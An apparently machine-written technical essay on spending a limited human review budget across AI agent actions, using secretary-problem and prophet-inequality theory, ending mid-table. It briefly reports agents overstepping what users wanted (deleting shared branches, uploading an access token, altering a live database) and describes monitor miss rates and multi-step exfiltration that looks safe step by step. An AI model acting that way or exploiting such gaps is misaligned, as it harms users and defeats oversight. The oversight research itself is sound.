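# Spending a Limited Human Review Budget on a Stream of AI Agent Actions

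## The problem of reviewing a few agent actions out of many

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it change things outside the conversation. Each use of a tool is an action. A coding agent runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. An agent that handles accounts may send a payment, and either kind may deploy a new version of a program for live use. Nearly all of these actions are harmless, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents in which agents inside the company deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter the structure of a live database.

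The usual safeguard is an approval gate, software that holds a proposed action until a person approves or rejects it. Claude Code, a coding agent, requests approval by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, and Anthropic reports that approving so many leads people to stop checking them closely.

Properly reviewing every agent action takes far more time than people have. At eight minutes a review, one person can review 60 actions in an eight-hour day. If an organisation's agents take 2,000 actions a day, reviewing them all requires more than 33 people, and each new agent adds more review work. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites a press report that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 proposed code changes a week, with human review still in place, and points out that output can grow faster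 than the number of people authorised to accept its consequences.

Several works from 2026 therefore treat human attention as a budget. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares a guard that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second can be less safe because every routine request uses attention the reviewer will need for the dangerous one. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) likewise describes supervising a fleet of agents as allocating scarce attention. Jarmak calls escalation to a human "a budgeted online decision", where "online" means that each case must be decided before anyone has seen the later ones.

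Automated monitors reduce the problem but don't remove it. Claude Code's auto mode allows file reads and edits inside the project without checking them and passes most other actions to a classifier, a second model that judges whether the user authorised them. On 10,000 real actions, the classifier's fast first stage flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second stage cut that to 0.4%, but the two stages together let through 17% of a separate set of 52 real actions that had overstepped what the user wanted. On a stream of 2,000 mostly harmless actions, the first stage alone would raise about 170 false alarms, nearly three times what one reviewer can read, and the full pipeline would raise about 8. A reviewer could check all 8 and still have most of the day's reviews left, but a yes-or-no flag doesn't indicate which unflagged actions to use them on.

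Weighing the penalties for errors without a review budget can instead send too many actions to the human. Turan scored 125 hand-labelled agent actions, most of them deliberately hard, and assigned a penalty of 50 points for letting a forbidden action through, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for a needless request to the human. The rule with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to the human. Turan acknowledges that the 50-to-1 ratio drives this result. But any rule that compares penalties one action at a time ignores the possibility that a later action may need the review it uses up.

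### The model

Each day, *n* actions arrive one after another, forming the action stream. A monitor first gives each action a score, an automated estimate of how likely it is to be harmful. Turan's guard, for instance, produces a whole number from 0 to 100. Using that score and the record of the day so far, a policy must immediately either send the action to a human or let it through. It can send at most *k* actions a day, where *k* is the review budget. An action that the policy lets through runs immediately, so it can't be stopped later, and a review can't be recovered once used.

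Apart from its vocabulary, this is the multi-secretary problem that Arlotto and Gurvich (2017) define in *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem*. Candidates arrive in turn, and an employer may hire up to *k* of them. Every decision is final, and the employer aims to maximize the expected total ability of those hired. The candidates' abilities are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution, which the employer knows. Arlotto and Gurvich also distinguish static from adaptive policies, which matters for reviews. A static policy fixes its rule in advance, even if the rule varies with the time of day, while an adaptive policy changes its rule as it uses the budget. Both usually send an arriving action to a human if its value is above a threshold.

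### What a review is worth

The policy needs something to maximise. The monitor's estimate of risk is the obvious candidate, but a review does good only by preventing loss, and a high risk does not guarantee that it will. The value of a review is the loss that it prevents on average, given what the overseer knows beforehand:

value of a review = chance of harm × loss if harm occurs × catch rate

The catch rate is the probability that a reviewer who sees a harmful action stops it, and it can only be found by measuring real reviewers. Suppose two actions would each cost 100,000 dollars if harmful. The first is a long obfuscated script with a 5% chance of harm, which a reviewer would recognise one time in fifty. Reviewing it is worth 0.05 × 100,000 × 0.02 = 100 dollars. The second is a one-line command that deletes a database. It has a 1% chance of being a mistake, which a reviewer would notice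 nine times in ten, so reviewing it is worth 0.01 × 100,000 × 0.9 = 900 dollars. Reviewing the command is worth nine times as much even though the script is five times as likely to be harmful.

The catch rate also depends on the timing of the review and the reviewer's authority. Jarmak notes that if an action becomes irreversible at deployment, a checkpoint after deployment can only record what happened. The catch rate there is zero, however skilled the reviewer. It is also zero when the reviewer has no power to stop the action.

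Social services face a similar gap between risk and value. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models caseworkers who follow a rule to house the most vulnerable household first, but can override it a limited number of times for households that would gain more. Vulnerability and gain are independent in the model, so when two households arrive together, the rule picks the one that would gain more only half the time. For agent actions, risk and the value of review are more closely related because a higher chance of harm directly raises that value, but ranking by one still differs from ranking by the other. Turan's guard ranks by risk, and Turan leaves to future work a policy based on the expected benefit of review given the remaining attention.

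The formula doesn't account for reviewers sometimes blocking harmless actions, or for delays to work that depends on a held action. An overseer who can estimate these losses should subtract them from the value of reviewing each action. If the result is negative, the overseer should let the action through without review, even on a day with reviews to spare.

### A running example

Suppose agents take 2,000 actions a day and the overseer can review 60 of them. A harmful action costs $125,000, and a reviewer who sees one stops it 80% of the time. The actions fall into four classes by monitor score. All the figures are hypothetical and chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

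| Share of actions | Average number a day | Chance of harm | Value of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 1% | 1,000 dollars |
| 4% | 80 | 0.1% | 100 dollars |
| 20% | 400 | 0.01% | 10 dollars |
| 75% | 1,500 | about 0 | 0 dollars |

The top value is 0.01 × 125,000 × 0.8, and the others are calculated the same way. Reviewing a random action prevents an average of 16 dollars of loss, so 60 random reviews a day prevent an average of 960 dollars of loss.

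Someone who could see all 2,000 scores in advance would do far better. They would review the 20 or so actions in the top class and use the other 40 reviews on the second class, for 20 × 1,000 + 40 × 100 = 24,000 dollars on an average day.

A simple policy without foresight reviews every action worth 10 dollars or more, first come, first served. Those actions are worth 64 dollars on average, so 60 reviews yield 3,840 dollars. But a quarter of all actions qualify, so the budget runs out after about 240 actions, less than an eighth of the way through the day. Every later action runs unchecked, including, on average, 17 or 18 of the 20 most worth reviewing.

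The $125,000 figure matters less than it may seem. Pokharel and colleagues prove that in their model, multiplying every gain by a constant multiplies the best threshold by the same constant and doesn't change the probability of using an override at any stage. The same holds here, so an overseer who misjudges every loss by the same factor still reviews the right actions. Misjudging the losses of one class relative to another leads the overseer to review the wrong ones.

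### The hidden truth and the hindsight benchmark

The values in the table are averages. Reviewing an action in the top class saves 100,000 dollars on average if the action is harmful and nothing if it is harmless, but the policy has no way to distinguish the two. Most theorems about choosing from a sequence assume that each item's value is known on arrival, so they do not obviously apply.

Assaf, Goldstein and Samuel-Cahn (2001), in *A Statistical Version of Prophet Inequalities*, showed how to apply prophet inequalities when payoffs are hidden. Each item has a hidden payoff *X* and a visible signal *Z*. The decision maker knows their joint distribution, and the pairs are independent across items. Let *W* be the expected payoff given the signal. A rule that uses only signals collects the same amount on average whether it is counted in *X* or in *W*, because an item's payoff is independent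 of the other items' signals. A forecaster who sees every signal in advance can do no better on average than take the item with the largest *W*. Both sides of the comparison therefore reduce to an ordinary problem in which the *W*s are the visible values, so any guarantee for that problem also applies here. Their proof covers a single selection, but the same argument extends to *k* selections because the total is a sum and the argument applies to each term.

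For an overseer, *W* is the value of a review. The result assumes that the overseer knows how the monitor's scores relate to harm. If actions that the monitor rates at 1% cause harm 3% of the time, the overseer is using the wrong *W*, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply. *Learning in Prophet Inequalities with Noisy Observations* (2026) studies the harder case in which the decision maker must also learn the distribution of rewards.

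The fair comparison for a review policy is therefore the hindsight benchmark, which is the loss prevented by someone who sees all the day's scores in advance and reviews the *k* most valuable actions, without knowing which are harmful. In the example, this is 24,000 dollars a day. A stronger benchmark assumes the reviewer also knows which actions are harmful. The example averages only 0.32 harmful actions a day, so this reviewer would almost never run out of reviews and would prevent 32,000 dollars of loss a day. A perfect monitor could add the 8,000-dollar difference, but no review policy can recover it from the present scores.

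With a smaller budget, the stronger benchmark, which assumes knowledge of the truth, becomes useless as a standard. An overseer with one review a day would obtain 1,000 dollars with hindsight over the scores and about 27,000 dollars by knowing the truth. Assaf and colleagues construct a case in which the signals are pure noise and the advantage of knowing the truth approaches a factor of *n*, the number of items. *Online Resource Allocation with Samples* (2022) also uses the weaker benchmark and finds the stronger one very hard to compete with.

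### Regret and competitive ratio

Write *v*ₜ for the value of reviewing action *t*, and let *x*ₜ be 1 if the policy reviews it and 0 if not. The regret of a policy is the benchmark's expected total minus its own:

regret = E[sum of the *k* largest *v*ₜ] − E[sum of *v*ₜ*x*ₜ]

Here E is the average over possible days. Arlotto and Gurvich use this definition, and *Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) uses it for a wider class of problems. In the running example, random review has a regret of $23,040 a day and first-come review has a regret of $20,160 a day.

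A policy's competitive ratio is the share of the benchmark it is guaranteed to reach on average in the worst case the assumptions allow. First-come review obtains $3,840 of $24,000, a share of 0.16, but that is its result on one kind of day, not its competitive ratio. If the same actions arrived with 60 of the ten-dollar ones first, it would obtain $600, a share of 0.025.

Competitive ratio and regret can rank policies differently. *Additively Competitive Secretaries* (Mahdian, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies the choice of a single item when values lie between 0 and 1 and arrive in random order. The classical rule is to observe the first 37% of the sequence (a fraction 1/*e*) without choosing, then take the first item better than all those before it. No rule has a better competitive ratio. But if one item is worth 1 and the others nearly nothing, the classical rule misses the good one almost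 two times in three, so its regret is about 0.632. The paper gives a rule whose regret never exceeds 0.190.

They argue that regret is the more sensible measure when values are money, because both money and the regrets of separate decisions can be added up. Prevented losses are amounts of money, and an overseer who runs the same policy every working day cares about the total for the year, which favours regret for this problem. The ratio still has the advantage of not requiring an estimate of how large the losses are, since doubling all of them doubles the regret but leaves the ratio unchanged.

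A regret bound means little until it is compared with the benchmark. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (2013) illustrates this with a seller who has *B* items to sell at a price of at most 1 each. A bound above *B* is uninformative, because a seller who sells nothing meets it. In the running example, any bound of 24,000 dollars a day or more is uninformative for the same reason, since an overseer who reviews nothing meets it.

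### What the decision maker knows

Three families of results bear on the problem, and they differ mainly in how much the decision maker knows at the start.

In a secretary problem, the values can be any numbers, and the decision maker knows in advance only that they will arrive in random order. With one item to choose, the best possible competitive ratio is 1/*e*, about 0.37.

A prophet inequality concerns a gambler who knows each value's distribution in advance. The values are independent but may come from different distributions. Ma (2025), in *4.5 Proofs of the basic Prophet Inequality*, gives several proofs that a gambler who can choose only one value can always collect, on average, at least half of what a prophet who foresees every value collects.

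In bandits with knapsacks, the decision maker does not know the distributions and learns what an option yields only by trying it. Every trial consumes a limited resource, so trials made to learn about the options use the same budget as trials made to earn reward.

Despite its name, the multi-secretary problem of Arlotto and Gurvich assumes a known distribution, so it is closer to the prophet inequalities than to the classical secretary problem. Any of the three settings could fit an overseer, depending on what the overseer knows. An overseer with months of stable logs can estimate the distribution, which fits the prophet inequalities. After a change of model, the old distribution may no longer hold. If the monitor's scores still translate correctly into values, the overseer then faces something like a secretary problem. If nobody knows what a given score is worth until reviews reveal it,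 the bandit setting fits best.

### The assumptions

The simplest version of the model, with i.i.d. values and a fixed number of reviews, makes eight assumptions, each of which can fail for agents.

- The overseer knows the distribution of values. That takes records of how often each class of action turns out harmful, and in the running example the third class produces about 15 harmful actions a year.
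- Values are independent. Ma's first proof relies on this when it multiplies the chance that the choice is still available by the expected excess of the current value over the threshold. Agents work through tasks in long runs, so one risky action may well announce another.
- Values add up. Turan gives the sequence of reading a secret, writing it to a public file and publishing the file, in which each step can look safe alone. Stopping one step there removes most of the value of reviewing the rest.
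- Decisions are immediate and final, although a real gate can often hold an action for an hour.
- Every review takes equally long, whether it concerns a one-line command or a change to forty files.
- Results are visible: the overseer eventually learns whether an action was harmful, including the actions that no human reviewed.
- The stream ignores the rule. Neither the agents nor anyone trying to manipulate them behaves differently because of where the threshold lies.
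- The reviewer does not tire, so the catch rate on the sixtieth review of the day equals the catch rate on the first.

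## Setting a review threshold when the distribution of values is known and stable

When values are drawn i.i.d. from a distribution the overseer knows, a short recursion gives the best policy, and simpler rules perform nearly as well.

### The optimal threshold

Let *G*(*m*, *r*) be the most loss that any policy can prevent, on average, with *m* actions still to arrive and *r* reviews left. Suppose the next action has value *v*. Reviewing it yields *v* and leaves *r* − 1 reviews for the other *m* − 1 actions, while letting it through leaves all *r*. The policy takes the better option each time, which gives the recursion in Arlotto and Gurvich:

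*G*(*m*, *r*) = E[ max{ *v* + *G*(*m* − 1, *r* − 1), *G*(*m* − 1, *r*) } ]

*G* is zero when no actions or no reviews remain. Reviewing is at least as good as letting through when

*v* ≥ *G*(*m* − 1, *r*) − *G*(*m* − 1, *r* − 1)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It is also the shadow price of a review, meaning the value that one more review would add over the rest of the day. It depends on the number of actions and reviews left, but not on how much loss the policy has already prevented. Zhang (2026), in *Tight Lower Bounds for the Multi-Secretary Problem via Bellman Certificates*, writes the recursion to show that each new arrival adds the average amount by which its value exceeds the threshold, where the excess counts as zero if the value is below the threshold.

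A day of four actions and two reviews is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose each action is worth $1,000 with probability 0.1, $100 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, for an average of $140. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the day.

- With one action and one review left, *G* = 140.
- With two actions and one review left, the threshold is 140, so the policy reviews only a $1,000 action and otherwise waits. *G* = 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 140 = 226.
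- With three actions and one review left, the threshold is 226 and *G* = 100 + 0.9 × 226 = 303.40.
- With two actions and two reviews left, the policy can review both, so *G* = 280.
- With three actions and two reviews left, the threshold is 280 − 226 = 54, so the policy also reviews a $100 action. *G* = 0.1 × 1,226 + 0.4 × 326 + 0.5 × 280 = 393.

Continuing in this way gives every threshold for the day.

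| Actions left, counting this one | Threshold with one review left | Threshold with two reviews left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $303.40 | $89.60 |
| 3 | $226 | $54 |
| 2 | $140 | $0 |
| 1 | $0 | $0 |

If the first action is worth $100, the policy reviews it because $100 exceeds the threshold of $89.60. It then saves its last review for a $1,000 action until only one action is left. Averaged over all possible streams, the policy prevents $488 of loss. Reviewing each action of nonzero value as it arrives, until the reviews run out, prevents an average of $455. Choosing which actions to review after knowing every value in advance would prevent $519.

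The running example has 2,000 actions and 60 reviews, so the same calculation produces a table of 120,000 thresholds. A computer does that quickly, but it is hard to see from the table why a policy succeeds or fails.

### Static thresholds

The simplest alternative is a static threshold, which sends every action above a fixed value to a human until the budget runs out. In the running example, an overseer might review the $1,000 and $100 classes and ignore the rest. These classes make up 5% of the stream and are worth $280 on average, so 60 reviews prevent 60 × 280 = $16,800 of loss. But 100 such actions arrive on an average day, so the budget runs out after about 1,200 actions and the last 40% of the day goes unreviewed. Reviewing only the $1,000 class covers the whole day and prevents $20,000 of loss, but leaves about 40 reviews unused.

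A better static policy lies between these two. It reviews every $1,000 action and each $100 action with probability one half, until the budget runs out. This selects 3% of actions, or 60 on an average day, with an average value of $400. If it selected exactly 60 every day, it would match the hindsight benchmark of $24,000. But the number varies with a standard deviation of nearly 8, so some reviews go unused on light days and the budget runs out early on heavy days. The policy therefore makes about 57 reviews a day on average and prevents about $22,800 a day in losses.

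Arnosti and Ma (2021), in *Tight Guarantees for Static Threshold Policies in the Prophet Secretary Problem*, show that this result is close to the worst that can happen. They set the threshold so that the expected number of qualifying actions equals *k*, choosing at random among ties. For i.i.d. values, this guarantees a competitive ratio of

1 − e^(−*k*) *k*^*k* / *k*!

To prove this, let *A* be the average value of a qualifying action. The hindsight reviewer makes at most *k* reviews, and the most valuable *k*/*n* share of actions averages *A*, so the hindsight total is at most *kA*. The static policy's reviews also average *A*, so its share of the benchmark is at least the expected number of reviews it makes, divided by *k*. The number of qualifying actions is binomial, and for a long stream it approaches a Poisson distribution with mean *k*, which gives the formula.

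The guarantee is 0.63 of the benchmark with one review, 0.87 with 10 and about 0.95 with 60. In the running example, 60 reviews guarantee about $22,770 of the $24,000, and the coin-tossing policy obtains barely more than that. When the number of reviews *k* is large, the guarantee falls short of the benchmark by a fraction close to 1/√(2π*k*), so halving the shortfall takes four times as many reviews.

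Arnosti and Ma also show that no static threshold, meaning one kept all day, can guarantee more. Their example resembles oversight of rare disasters. Almost every action has the same modest value. A huge value appears on very few days, but when *k* is 60 it accounts for about half of the benchmark on average. A threshold low enough to admit the ordinary actions uses up the budget almost at once and usually misses the huge one, while a threshold that excludes them leaves nearly every review unused. A rule that changed during the day would avoid this problem by reviewing only huge values until *k* actions remained, and then reviewing everything.

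Timing also helps in the running example. If the overseer reviews only $1,000 actions for the first half of the day and both classes after that, the expected number of qualifying actions is still 60. But when the budget runs out early, the missed actions average $280 instead of $400, so the total rises to about $23,150. This policy is still static because it doesn't depend on how many reviews are left.

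### The Budget-Ratio policy

Before each decision, Arlotto and Gurvich's Budget-Ratio policy divides the number of reviews remaining by the number of actions still expected. It then compares this ratio with a set of cut-offs, one for each class below the top.

To find the cut-off for a class, take the share of actions worth strictly more than that class, and add half the share of the class itself. In the running example, 1% of actions are worth more than $100 and 4% are worth exactly $100, so the cut-off for the $100 class is 1% + 2% = 3%. For the $10 class it is 5% + 10% = 15%. The policy then works as follows:

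- below 3%, it reviews only $1,000 actions;
- from 3% up to 15%, it also reviews $100 actions;
- from 15%, it also reviews $10 actions.

The day starts with 60 reviews for 2,000 actions, a ratio of exactly 3%. If the ratio rises slightly above 3%, the policy reviews 5% of arrivals, a higher share than the ratio, so the ratio tends to fall. If a run of $1,000 actions pushes the ratio below 3%, the policy reviews only 1% of arrivals, and the ratio tends to rise. In both cases, the number of reviews left moves back towards 3% of the remaining actions, closing the gap by two reviews per hundred actions on average. If the day started with a higher ratio, such as 4%, the ratio would drift down to 3% and then stay near it.

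This pull keeps regret bounded. A static policy's chance errors accumulate because its later decisions don't offset them. Arlotto and Gurvich prove that under the Budget-Ratio policy, the probability of a large deviation is exponentially smaller when more actions are left. The ratio therefore stays near its cut-off until the last few actions, and the expected number of actions left when it moves away is bounded by a constant that doesn't depend on *n* or *k*. Until then, the policy reviews every action in the classes above the marginal one and uses all its other reviews on the marginal class. It can make mistakes only at the end of the day, when a single review changes the ratio substantially, for example by five percentage points with 20 actions left.

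Working backwards through the last part of the day gives a regret of a little over $200 for the running example.

| Policy | Loss prevented a day | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 and $100 classes, first come, first served | $16,800 | $7,200 |
| $1,000 class only | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| $1,000 class always, $100 class half the time | $22,800 | $1,200 |
| $1,000 class only for half the day, then both | $23,150 | $850 |
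| Budget-Ratio | about $23,800 | a little over $200 |

The remaining regret comes from using the last reviews too readily. With one review left, the Budget-Ratio policy uses it on a $100 action once 33 or fewer actions remain. The optimal policy waits until nine remain, because until then the chance of catching a $1,000 action is worth more than reviewing the $100 one. In Arlotto and Gurvich's numerical comparisons, the Budget-Ratio policy comes very close to the optimum despite these end-of-day errors.

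The Budget-Ratio policy's dollar advantage over static policies grows with the length of the stream. Arlotto and Gurvich prove that every static policy has a regret of at least order √*n* when the budget comfortably covers the top class but is too small to reach the bottom one. An organisation with 100 times as many actions and reviews would lose about $12,000 a day with the coin-tossing policy, ten times as much as before, but still only a little over $200 with the Budget-Ratio policy. However, the loss from coin-tossing would fall from 5% to 0.5% of the benchmark, so a large organisation might still choose that policy for its simplicity.

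With a very small budget, adapting gains almost nothing. If the overseer had only ten reviews a day, more than ten $1,000 actions would nearly always arrive, and reviewing the first ten would lose less than a dollar a day on average. Arlotto and Gurvich's bound for this case is $5,000 a day. Their theorems are therefore a good guide to how regret grows, but they can greatly overstate its size in dollars.

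### When the marginal class is rare

Arlotto and Gurvich use an example from the computer scientist Robert Kleinberg to show that the limit on regret does depend on the probability of the rarest class. The example has three classes of action, ranked by value. The lowest has probability 1/2 + 2ε, the middle one 2ε and the highest 1/2 − 4ε, where ε is a small number. The stream has 1/ε² actions, and the budget covers half of them. If ε = 0.01, there are 10,000 actions and 5,000 reviews, and on average 4,600 actions are in the highest class and 200 in the middle one.

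If more than 5,000 top-class actions arrive, the best choice in hindsight is to review none of the middle class. If few enough arrive, it is to review all of it. The policy has to decide on about half the middle-class actions by the middle of the day, before it is clear which case applies. Reviewing many of them does worse than hindsight if top-class actions turn out to be plentiful, and reviewing few does worse if they turn out to be scarce. The policy's regret is at least proportional to 1/ε, so making the middle class ten times rarer, on a correspondingly longer stream, makes the regret at least about ten times larger.

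This is because the pull towards a cut-off is weak. Its strength is half the probability of the marginal class, which here is only ε per action. It therefore needs about 1/ε² actions to outweigh chance, which is the length of the whole stream. In the running example, the marginal class makes up 4% of actions, and the pull outweighs chance within roughly a hundred actions.

The handling of rare harms therefore depends mainly on where the rare class ranks. If it ranks at the top, the Budget-Ratio policy reviews every action in it while any budget remains, however rare those actions are, so the overseer mainly needs to keep a review in reserve. A rare class at the margin is harder to handle because the right decision depends on how many better actions will arrive later. Splitting the monitor's scores into many narrow classes can create rare marginal classes unnecessarily. *Dynamic Resource Allocation*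 notes that the bounds in existing constant-regret guarantees grow in proportion to the number of classes, so they are most informative when there are few classes.

### Continuous scores

Many monitors give a finely graded score instead of one of four classes. No two actions then have the same value, and the guarantee of bounded regret no longer holds.

In *The Multisecretary Problem with Continuous Valuations*, Bray (2019) studies values spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the budget ratio is 3%, the policy is to review an action if its value is in the top 3% of the distribution. Bray proves that this policy's regret is below ln(*n* + 1)/8 for a stream of *n* actions. When the budget is half the stream, even the optimal policy's regret exceeds ln(*n*)/16 − 1/4, so no policy can avoid logarithmic growth in that case.

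The hindsight cut-off, which is the value of the *k*-th best action, can be predicted only to within about 1/√*n*. A policy errs only on actions within that range, so the chance of an error on any one action is about 1/√*n*. Each error also loses about 1/√*n* in value, because the action reviewed and the action missed have nearly equal values. The expected loss per action is the product, 1/*n*, and adding this up as the number of remaining actions falls gives a logarithm. The policy makes on the order of √*n* mistakes in total, nearly all of them small. When actions fall into only a few value classes, a mistake loses more, but another action of the same value soon arrives and the policy can make up for it.

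If values were spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, Bray's general bound for 2,000 actions would be $950 a day. With a 3% review budget, the same calculation gives a bound of under $110 a day, compared with a benchmark of about $59,000.

Gaps in the distribution make the problem harder. A monitor might score actions as either almost certainly harmless or almost certainly harmful, with nothing in between. Suppose the high group makes up 3% of the stream and the budget ratio is also 3%. Each small fluctuation in the ratio then moves the threshold across the gap, and the policy reviews low-value actions that it should have let through. *Dynamic Resource Allocation* proves that such gaps can raise the regret of this rule to order √*n*, as bad as a static policy's. The remedy is to keep the threshold at the gap, reviewing the high group and ignoring the low one, until the ratio has clearly moved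 away from 3%.

The principle is more useful here than the published algorithm, which applies this remedy only until a final stretch whose length depends on the smallest group of values. If that group holds 1% of actions, the final stretch is about 2.9 million actions long, so the algorithm would never apply the remedy on a day with 2,000 actions. The same paper offers a more practical method that needs no such tuning. For each arriving action, it simulates many possible versions of the rest of the day, calculates the hindsight total for each version with and without a review now, and chooses the option with the better average. An overseer could draw these simulations from past logs.

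A gap in the distribution of values raises regret even under the best policy. Without a gap, regret can grow as slowly as ln *n*. Zhang proves that when values are spread evenly within two separated groups and the budget equals the expected size of the upper group, regret grows at least as fast as (ln *n*)², which matches the best known upper bound. If values also thin out towards the edges of the gap, as they would if the monitor gave few borderline scores, *Dynamic Resource Allocation* shows that regret can grow as a power of *n*, approaching √*n* in the most extreme cases.

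Most of these results assume that the budget grows in proportion to the stream, but an oversight budget may be a tiny share of it. *Optimal Dynamic Policies for the Multisecretary Problem with Many Candidates* (Abdallah and Sahin, 2026) keeps the number of selections fixed while the number of candidates grows without limit. It finds that the best policy replaces the number of candidates remaining with an "effective number" that depends on how likely extreme values are. *Multiunit I.I.D. Prophet Inequalities via Extreme Value Asymptotics* (2026) finds that a widely used rule that plans as if the future will match its average can have far more regret than the optimal policy when reviews are scarce relative to actions. An overseer with a handful of reviews for thousands of actions should therefore compute the optimal thresholds from the recursion instead of relying on the plain ratio.

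### Thresholds that need only a ranking

The recursion depends on the actual size of each value. If the middle value in the four-action example were $50 instead of $100, the threshold for the first action would fall to $56.80, and the policy would leave a middle-value first action unreviewed. A monitor that ranks actions correctly but misjudges how much they differ can therefore lead the optimal policy to the wrong decision. The simulation method has the same weakness because it adds up values.

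Arnosti and Ma's static threshold needs only the score that *k* actions a day exceed on average. They point out that it therefore works with any proxy that ranks cases correctly. In their example of vaccination by age, if the risk of death rises with age, officials can set the age limit from the number of doses and the ages of the population, without knowing how steeply the risk rises. The Budget-Ratio cut-offs also use only the order of the classes and their frequencies, and Bray's rule uses only an action's position in the distribution.

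If the monitor in the running example reported the chances of harm in its top three classes as 20%, 10% and 5%, instead of the true 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, all three rules would still send the same actions to a human. The static guarantee of 0.95 would still hold for the true values, since its proof doesn't use the reported ones. The class frequencies are also easy to measure, because the monitor scores every action and an overseer can count how many fall in each class without any human review. Estimating the true chance of harm takes many reviews.

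The overseer must still rank actions by the value of reviewing them, not by risk alone. If the classes differ in how severe the harm would be or how often a review would catch it, the overseer needs at least rough estimates of those differences to pick the right actions with any of these rules.

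## Guarantees when values differ through the day or share a cause

Agents rarely produce the same mix of actions all day. They may edit files in the morning and deploy the results in the afternoon, when mistakes cost far more. Suppose the running example still has 20 actions worth $1,000 and 80 worth $100 on an average day, but all the $1,000 actions fall in a release window covering the day's last 100 actions. The hindsight benchmark is still $24,000. The Budget-Ratio policy, which assumes i.i.d. values, keeps its remaining reviews near 3% of the remaining actions, so it enters the release window with only about three reviews. It has used the other 57 on $100 actions, so it prevents about 57 × 100 + 3 × 1,000 = $8,700 of loss.

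An overseer who knows the schedule can avoid this by running the backward recursion with a separate distribution for each part of the day. But agents finish work at unpredictable times, and the overseer may know what kinds of action to expect without knowing when. Prophet inequalities give guarantees for this case that hold even if the actions arrive in the worst possible order.

### A single review

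With one review and independent action values, an online policy can guarantee at least half the hindsight benchmark, which is the expected value of the day's best action. This result goes back to Krengel and Sucheston in the 1970s. *Prophet Inequalities via Linear Programming* (Bayrak, Pınar and Vohra, 2026) derives it by halving the hindsight solution and showing that an online policy can carry out the halved solution.

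A simple policy achieves this by setting a threshold τ at half the benchmark and reviewing the first action worth at least τ. The following proof is from *Prophet Inequalities with Linear Correlations and Augmentations* (Immorlica, Singla and Waggoner, 2020).

Let *P* be the probability that at least one action reaches τ, so that the policy uses its review. Whenever it does, it collects τ plus the excess of the action's value over τ. The first part averages *P*τ. An action contributes its excess only if the review is still available when it arrives. The chance of that is at least 1 − *P*, because with probability 1 − *P* the review goes unused all day. The action's value is independent of everything before it, so the average excess collected is at least 1 − *P* times the sum of all the actions' expected excesses. That sum is at least the expected excess of the best action alone, which is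 at least 2τ − τ = τ. Adding the two parts gives

expected loss prevented ≥ *P*τ + (1 − *P*)τ = τ

which is half the benchmark.

No policy can guarantee more than half of the average value an overseer could get with hindsight. Suppose the overseer can review only one of two actions. The first is always worth $1,000, and the second is worth $100,000 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise. Reviewing the first yields $1,000, and waiting for the second yields the same on average, so no policy can do better. With hindsight, the overseer would review the second action when it has value and the first when it doesn't, for an average of 0.01 × 100,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $1,990. As the probability that the second action has value shrinks and that value grows in proportion, the ratio of the best policy's average to the hindsight average approaches one half.

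Samuel-Cahn's 1984 rule sets the threshold at the median of the day's best value, which makes *P* one half. The proof above then gives half of τ plus half of the benchmark's excess over τ, which is again half the benchmark. *Threshold Dynamics and Correlated Prophet Inequalities* (Correa, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) shows that any threshold between the median and the earlier threshold also works.

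The half-benchmark threshold is safer than the median threshold when harm is rare. If every action is almost certain to be worth nothing, the median is zero, and a first action worth one cent will use up the review. Immorlica and colleagues prove that the half-benchmark threshold still collects half of the original benchmark if values rise above what the overseer planned for, even when the increases depend on earlier events. An overseer whose records understate some risks therefore keeps the original guarantee.

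### Several reviews

With *k* reviews, Alaei showed in 2011 that an adaptive policy can guarantee a share of

1 − 1/√(*k* + 3)

This is 0.5 with one review and about 0.87 with 60.

*Tight Guarantees for Multi-unit Prophet Inequalities and Online Stochastic Knapsack* (Jiang, Ma and Zhang, 2022) explains how the policy works. It chooses a threshold that, on average, at most *k* actions a day exceed, then gives each qualifying action the same chance of a review, however late it arrives. To keep that chance equal, the policy deliberately skips qualifying actions when it has already used many reviews.

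Skipping some qualifying actions leaves reviews available for later ones. Suppose there is one review and two actions, each of which qualifies with probability one half. If the policy always reviews the first action when it qualifies, the review is available for the second action only half the time. If the policy reviews a qualifying first action with probability two-thirds, it uses the review on that action one time in three, so the probability that the review is available for the second action is also two-thirds.

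A fixed threshold makes no such correction, so late actions are the most likely to arrive after the budget has run out. Chawla, Devanur and Lykouris (2020), in *Static pricing for multi-unit prophet inequalities*, reduce that risk by raising the threshold. The hindsight total is at most *k*τ plus the combined amount by which action values exceed τ. A fixed threshold collects a share of the first part equal to the share of the budget it uses, and at least a share of the second equal to the probability that the budget lasts all day. Raising the threshold lowers the first share and raises the second, so the guarantee is best when the two shares are equal.

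With 60 reviews, that happens when about 52 actions qualify on an average day, and the guarantee is about 0.86. In the running example, the overseer would review every $1,000 action and 40% of the $100 actions. If all the $1,000 actions fall in the release window, this prevents about $22,800 of loss, more than two and a half times what the Budget-Ratio policy prevents. Aiming for 60 qualifying actions would prevent only about $21,000 of loss, because whenever the budget ran out early, the actions that missed a review would be worth $1,000 each.

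For budgets of 2 to 20 reviews, this fixed threshold has a better guarantee than Alaei's formula. Alaei's policy guarantees every action the same chance, which isn't necessary for a high total value. A fixed threshold gives early actions a better chance than late ones and can still achieve a higher total.

Jiang and colleagues later found the best constants for adaptive policies. They compare these policies with a slightly more generous benchmark that must stay within *k* reviews only on average, so their guarantees also hold against the hindsight benchmark.

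| Reviews | Alaei's formula | Best fixed threshold | Best adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.615 |
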